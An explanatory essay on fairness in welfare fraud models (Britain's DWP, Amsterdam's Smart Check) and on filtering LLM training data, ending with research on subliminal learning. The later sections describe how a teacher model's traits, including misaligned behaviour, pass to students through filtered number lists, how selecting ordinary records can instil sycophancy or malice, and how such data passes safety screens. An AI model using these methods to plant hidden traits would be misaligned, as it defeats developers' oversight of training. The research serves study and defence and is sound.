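Britain's Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) uses a model to look for fraud in requests for advances, which are early payments to new claimants of the benefit Universal Credit. DWP's *Universal Credit Advances Model* (2025) reports the department's own fairness analysis for the year to March 2025. The model referred non-UK nationals to staff 2.27 times as often as UK nationals. Staff then refused payment about equally often in both groups (the ratio was 0.97, which isn't significantly different from 1). The department treats referral rates that match the rates of confirmed fraud as a sign that a model is working, and it concluded that concerns about discrimination were minimal.

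That is roughly predictive parity, but the result would look very different by the measure Amsterdam chose. Suppose 1,000 people from each group ask for an advance, the model refers 100 UK nationals and 227 others, and half of the UK nationals' referrals are correct. Then about 50 UK nationals and 117 non-UK nationals are wrongly referred. As a share of each group, wrong referrals are more than twice as common for non-UK nationals, whatever the share of correct referrals.

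The consequences of a wrong flag are one reason a government might accept this. In Amsterdam, a flag could lead to a home visit. In Britain, the typical person the model wrongly refers gets the money a day later, though that delay may matter more to someone who can't buy food that day.

Claimants aged 55 to 65 were 2.8 times as likely to be referred as those aged 35 to 44, but their referrals were only 58% as likely to be correct. The department decided to retrain the model and keep using it in the meantime. It could not test for differences by race because too few of the people referred had answered the optional questions about race.

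The British system has a source of labels that Amsterdam lacked. The department also sends staff a random sample of requests that the model rates as low-risk, without telling them a request's rating or whether the model referred it. This lets the department look for fraud that the model misses, and makes the model's rating less likely to influence the label. The model finds about three times as much fraud per case as a random sample does.

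The DWP's Universal Credit anti-fraud algorithm finds little in absolute terms. Civil Service World's *What is the cost of DWP's UC anti-fraud algorithm?* reports that it directly saved less than £5 million in three years, by identifying about 7,000 requests that staff then rejected. *Secretive DWP Welfare Algorithms Put Millions' Rights at Risk*, by the anti-surveillance campaign group Big Brother Watch, says, citing internal documents, that the model has consistent and statistically significant bias.

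In August 2026 the body that monitors EU citizens' rights in Britain closed an inquiry into the model without further action. According to IMA's *DWP’s fraud investigations, risk reviews and suspensions of Universal Credit* (2026), information from officials, some of it classified, assured the body that nationality is not a risk factor in the model. That alone is weak reassurance, because Smart Check didn't use nationality either, yet its first model flagged far more non-Dutch people.

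*Nationaliteit in de Sociale Zekerheid* (2025), by the Dutch government's audit service, examines the safeguards that four national social security organisations have for using data on nationality. It does not investigate whether the organisations follow the rules in practice, so it doesn't show whether their models treat people equally.

### Was Amsterdam right to stop?

Some people who worked on Smart Check thought the city gave up too early. Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, wanted about another 12 months to test and improve the model. Loek Berkers, one of its data scientists, points out that stopping was also a decision, because the city went back to caseworkers whom its own analysis had found biased against women and Dutch nationals. Jiahao Chen, an AI ethics consultant, asks why people hold AI systems to a higher standard than human staff, whose bias nobody had tried to correct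 systematically. The city promised a report on human bias in the welfare process, but by mid-2025 it had postponed the report several times.

In March 2022, the Participation Council, a panel that includes welfare recipients and their advocates, had asked the city to drop the project. It argued that only about 3% of applications are fraudulent and that scoring everybody was disproportionate. Anke van der Vliet, one of its members, agrees that the old process also discriminated, and says the council had always said so. Elisabeth IJmker, a city councillor, asked whether the money could have paid for more staff to talk to people in person. De Zwart thinks the city should look for people who are entitled to welfare but don't apply.

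Berkers and Chen are right that the caseworkers' bias is no better than the model's. But using a biased model on people needs some benefit to justify it, and there was none in the pilot, where the model led to more investigations and its flags were hardly more accurate. De Koning also conceded that the city could not definitely say the model wasn't discriminating. These were good reasons to stop using it on live applications, but the city could have kept testing it with a higher cut-off and, as in the first trial, no consequences for applicants.

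Such tests would still need labels for ordinary applicants, and getting them would mean investigating many innocent people. If 3% of applications are fraudulent, the city would have to investigate about 3,300 people chosen at random to find 100 cases, and some 3,200 of them would have done nothing wrong. Until 2007, Amsterdam had an even more drastic policy of visiting every applicant at home.

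## Can text be filtered well enough to keep unwanted traits out of a language model?

Amsterdam's team could in principle have read all 3,400 of its training records, but a large language model's training text comes mostly from the web and can run to hundreds of millions of documents, too many for anyone to read. This text also has no outcome column to reweight, because the model trains by predicting the next token (a word or piece of a word). Developers therefore rely mainly on filtering, both to remove junk and to keep the model from picking up unwanted traits, such as abusive language or knowledge that could help someone make a weapon.

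### How web text is filtered

Many developers start from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. *The RefinedWeb Dataset for Falcon LLM* (2023) describes a typical pipeline for filtering it. The pipeline first discards pages by their address, using a blocklist of 4.6 million domains and a score for suspicious words in the address. It then removes about half of the documents because they aren't in English, 24% of the rest because their quality is poor, and 12% because they are duplicates.

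Developers filter documents by their content in several ways. A word blocklist removes any document that contains a listed word. A quality classifier is a small model trained to recognise text that resembles a trusted source, such as Wikipedia. A toxicity classifier is trained on comments that people have labelled as abusive. *Data Caricatures* (2025), which evaluates 16 filters, also describes newer ones that use a large language model to rate each document.

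All of these tests depend on somebody's judgement. A classifier trained with Wikipedia as its example of good writing will tend to give low scores to good writing in a very different style.

### Whose writing the C4 blocklist removed

C4 is a collection of English web pages from April 2019 that Google used to train its T5 model. Its builders dropped documents with fewer than five sentences and any that a language detector gave less than a 99% probability of being English. They also dropped every document containing a word from a list that includes "sex" and was originally made to keep rude words out of a search engine's suggestions.

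Dodge, Sap and colleagues (2021), in *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora*, rebuilt the collection without the blocklist to see what it had removed. The list had cut the collection from 395 million documents to 365 million, removing 8% of the documents but 21% of the tokens. The removed documents averaged more than three times the length of the others. One likely reason is that a long document has more chances to contain a listed word, whatever its subject.

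The auditors sorted 100,000 of the removed documents into 50 clusters by topic. Only 31% were in largely sexual clusters. Other clusters covered science, medicine, law and politics. Words for sexual orientation, such as "lesbian" and "gay", were more strongly associated with removal than words for race or ethnicity, and some of the removed documents were about same-sex marriage.

They also estimated which variety of English each document was written in, using a model trained on 60 million tweets and US census data.

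| Variety of English | Share of its documents removed by the blocklist | Share of the finished collection |
|---|---|---|
| African American | 42% | 0.07% |
| Hispanic-aligned | 32% | 0.09% |
| White-aligned | 6.2% | 97.8% |
| Other | 7.2% | about 2% |

These labels describe the language, not the author, and a model trained on tweets may misjudge web pages. The table also shows that the blocklist was not the main reason African American English was so rare. Without the blocklist, its share would have been about 0.11% instead of 0.07%. Most of the shortage must come from earlier steps, such as which websites the archive covers, or from how the tweet model classifies formal writing.

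Dodge and colleagues recommend against blocklists. They expect models trained on data filtered with them to work worse on text by and about minorities, though they did not train a model to check. They also found that the filters had missed test answers in C4. For three kinds of task, including summarising, 2% to 25% of the correct answers in the test sets were already in C4, so a model could score well by copying them.

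### Have filters improved?

Stranisci and Hardmeier (2025), in *What Are They Filtering Out?*, surveyed 55 technical reports on language models and tested the filters those reports described. The filters reduced harmful content but also worsened the underrepresentation of groups vulnerable to discrimination in the data.

A follow-up, *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models* (Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues, 2026), audited four filters on sentences from Common Crawl that mention people's gender or origin. The filters were C4's word list, a list of slurs and two classifiers. The audit reports that automatic systems flag text about transgender people, women and Central Americans too often. Among the four filters, the C4 list accounts for most of this excess. It flagged 77% of the sentences about transgender people, compared with 49% of those about cisgender people, and 99% of the sentences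 about Central Americans. The two classifiers flagged 8% and 0.4% of the sentences about Central Americans, and the list of slurs flagged sentences about transgender people slightly less often than others.

These percentages cover only sentences that at least one of the four filters flagged. They show which filter was responsible for the flags, but not whether a sentence about a transgender person is more likely to be flagged.

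Two linguistics students then judged 500 sentences and would have kept 88.5% of what the filters flagged. The researchers deliberately picked many sentences on which the systems disagreed, so this figure isn't the filters' general rate of false alarms. One classifier flagged a sentence about how doctors examine warts, while all four filters passed an advert for sexual webcam shows. The students marked 41 sentences for removal because the text treated sex workers as goods, but wanted to keep 22 others so that sex workers would not disappear from the data.

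*Safety Pretraining* (2025) screens text more carefully, using the worse of two scores, one from a classifier trained on 10,000 expert-annotated examples and one from a language model. This catches more harmful text but also flags more harmless text. If each method wrongly flags 3% of harmless documents, the two together could flag up to 6%. To avoid losing useful information, the developers also rewrite some harmful documents to include an explanation of the harm.

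### Removing one subject

Filtering works much better when the target is a narrow body of knowledge. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tried to keep a model from learning biology that could help someone build a weapon. They compiled a list of technical terms from 24,453 papers and other documents on the subject, then removed every training document that contained at least two of those terms. In a second version, a classifier checked the documents flagged in the data for the last phase of training and restored those it classified as harmless.

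The stricter version removed 8.4% of the main training documents. The filtered models did no better than chance on one test of the dangerous knowledge, in which they had to judge each possible answer separately, and did about as well as an unfiltered model on general tests. They also resisted relearning the knowledge when trained on 300 million tokens of relevant text, more than ten times as much as models could withstand when developers had tried to suppress the knowledge after training. But the filtered models could still use dangerous information if a person or a web search supplied it in the prompt. General tests would also probably not detect a loss like the one in C4, because so little of the text is in a minority dialect.

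Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, removed individual tokens instead of whole documents. They tried to remove medical knowledge, a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge, while preserving biology. Filtering whole documents is less precise. If a page about a football match contains one paragraph about knee surgery, the filter must either discard the football or keep the surgery. Even small fragments matter, because an earlier model, GPT-2, learned some French from scraps quoted on English pages.

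The largest model tested had 1.8 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). With medical tokens removed, it predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with about one seven-thousandth of the computing power. Removing whole documents had a much weaker effect, equivalent to training with about one thirtieth of the computing power. The token-filtered model scored near chance on two medical exams, with no noticeable loss in biology or other subjects. The gap between filtered and unfiltered models grew with size, even though larger models might be expected to learn more from whatever a filter misses. All of these models are tiny by current standards, so the trend matters more than the individual scores.

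Filtering out toxic text has been less successful. O'Brien and colleagues tested models from *Safety Pretraining* and found that the filtered ones did not consistently resist attacks better than unfiltered ones. They suggest that a filter can find the small set of documents that teach a precise fact, but a tendency to be abusive or to go along with harmful requests doesn't depend on any particular knowledge. If they are right, a model could still learn the tendency from plenty of other text after the worst examples were removed.

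### A preference for cats, hidden in numbers

Even a perfect filter for harmful words would miss a trait that the words don't express. Cloud and colleagues showed this in 2025 with an effect they called subliminal learning. It appears during fine-tuning, which means training a finished model further on a smaller dataset. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), who repeated the experiment in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, describe the steps:

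1. The researchers tell a model, the teacher, that it loves cats and thinks about them all the time.
2. They ask it to continue lists of three-digit numbers, such as 378, 232, 489, 550.
3. They discard every answer that contains anything except numbers and separators.
4. They fine-tune a copy of the original model, the student, on 10,000 of the remaining answers. The student never gets the instruction about cats.
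5. They ask the student for its favourite animal.

The student often says cats. Cloud and colleagues found the effect reliably in OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 models, but for only four animals in Qwen, a smaller model with public weights. The method can also pass on misaligned behaviour, which worries safety researchers.

The numbers can carry the trait because the instruction slightly changes which ones the teacher picks. Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning as Trait-Direction Drift*, measure this with a gap for each answer:

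gap = log P(answer, given the instruction) − average log P(answer, given neutral instructions)

They prove that the average gap in the teacher's answers is positive whenever the instruction changes those answers at all. Suppose that loving cats makes the teacher start an answer with a 7 in 12% of cases instead of 10%. The average gap per answer is then

0.12 × ln(0.12/0.10) + 0.88 × ln(0.88/0.90) ≈ 0.0021

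This gap is far too small to notice in any one answer. But over 10,000 answers the gaps in log-probability add up to about 21, which makes the whole dataset more than a billion times as probable with the instruction as without it. A filter that checks each answer's format would find nothing to remove.

In *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) studied why a student that imitates the teacher's numbers would start to like cats. They found that the instruction to like cats pushes the teacher's internal calculations in a consistent direction, which makes the teacher talk about cats and also changes its habits with numbers. The filter removes the talk of cats but leaves the number habits. A student with the same starting point can imitate those habits by learning roughly the same push, so it comes to like cats too. When the researchers cancelled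 the push in the teacher but kept the instruction, almost nothing passed to the student. The effect of the push also predicted which traits would fail to transfer. For four of 16 animals, including raccoons and frogs, applying the push directly did not make the model prefer the animal, and students did not learn those preferences either.

This also explains why the effect usually fails when the student comes from a different base model. A different model links its number patterns to different things. In Blank and colleagues' tests, the push taken from one model made that model worse at predicting another model's numbers. Liu and colleagues also found much weaker transfer between models, even when they picked the examples that should have been most informative for the student.

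### Is the effect an artefact of the training method?

Cloud and colleagues fine-tuned their public models with LoRA, a method that saves compute by freezing the original model and training a small adapter on top of it. Nief and colleagues varied the adapter's size, called its rank, and found that the effect grew and then shrank as the rank increased. It was strongest at rank 8 for cats and rank 64 for eagles, and the preference for dolphins never transferred. The effect disappeared with full fine-tuning, which adjusts the whole model. Blank and colleagues independently found no effect under full fine-tuning in three public models.

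The prompt also matters. Qwen normally starts every conversation with a hidden line giving its name and maker, and the student was trained with that line in place. The table shows how often students trained on a wolf-loving teacher's numbers mentioned wolves. Without any adapter, the rate was 8.9%.

| Adapter rank | Tested with the training prompt | Tested with no prompt | Tested with a prompt naming ChatGPT |
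|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.0% | 11.4% | 16.8% |
| 8 | 20.8% | 12.9% | 18.8% |
| 32 | 50.4% | 12.9% | 19.9% |
| 128 | 37.1% | 10.8% | 16.8% |
| 256 | 22.0% | 10.7% | 15.5% |

At rank 32, the preference for wolves rose from 8.9% to 50.4% with the training prompt, but only to 12.9% with no prompt. Even that small rise may not be learning, because the no-prompt figures hardly change with rank. They may just be the rate at which Qwen mentions wolves without a prompt.

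The effect was concentrated in the prompt. Most of it disappeared when the researchers switched the adapter off only at the word "Qwen". When they trained and tested with a prompt naming ChatGPT instead, wolves appeared in up to 97.9% of answers. Nief and colleagues conclude that subliminal learning is a fragile artefact and an unreliable way to pass on behaviour.

### What the dispute leaves standing

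Even if the effect is an artefact of the training method, it can still cause trouble, because LoRA is widespread in commercial fine-tuning services and many applications use the same default prompt in training and deployment. Cloud and colleagues got their most consistent results through OpenAI's own service, which doesn't disclose how it fine-tunes, so outsiders can't tell whether LoRA explains them. The critics also tested mainly harmless preferences in small models. In Liu and colleagues' LoRA experiments, 29.55% of a student model's answers were misaligned after it trained on numbers from a malicious teacher model.

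A dataset can carry a trait even if a student trained on it doesn't pick the trait up. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (Hu, Koyejo and Potts, 2026) describes a program that searches for the instruction that would make a dataset most probable. Given only the filtered numbers and the model that wrote them, it produced an instruction naming the right animal in 18 of 20 attempts. It also worked on data from Llama models, whose students had hardly changed. Hu and colleagues then altered the training, either by adding 16 random tokens to the prompt or by adjusting only the table that turns tokens into numbers. Either change brought out the preference in the Llama students, which shows that the trait was in the data even though the usual training hadn't passed it on.

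Using a different base model isn't a complete defence either. Hu and colleagues took 740,000 existing pairs of answers, each with one answer marked as better, and used a small model to select the 25,000 that best fitted an instruction to be sycophantic. They then made another selection with an instruction to be evil. Training on these selections strengthened the intended trait in the small model and in four unrelated ones. They wrote no new text, so the change came entirely from which ordinary records they kept, which means filtering can also put a trait into a model.

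Balcells Obeso and colleagues reported in October 2026 that training data can pass a safety screen and still make a small model misaligned.

Some defences act on the training instead of the text. Liu and colleagues penalised the student for moving in the direction of a known trait, which cut its misaligned answers from 29.55% to 6.45% with little loss of accuracy on the number task. This method only works if the developer knows which trait to look for. *Defence against the dark arts of distillation* (2026) shows animal preferences spreading through eight new kinds of task. It also offers a method that does not need the trait to be named in advance, and reports that this method prevents the transfer without harming performance. Hu and colleagues' search can also find an unknown trait, but it sometimes invents details. One instruction it recovered from the sycophancy data included a warning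 about carbohydrates. When they ran the search on randomly chosen pairs of answers, it almost always returned generic instructions that hinted at neither sycophancy nor malice, so false alarms about those two traits seem to be rare.
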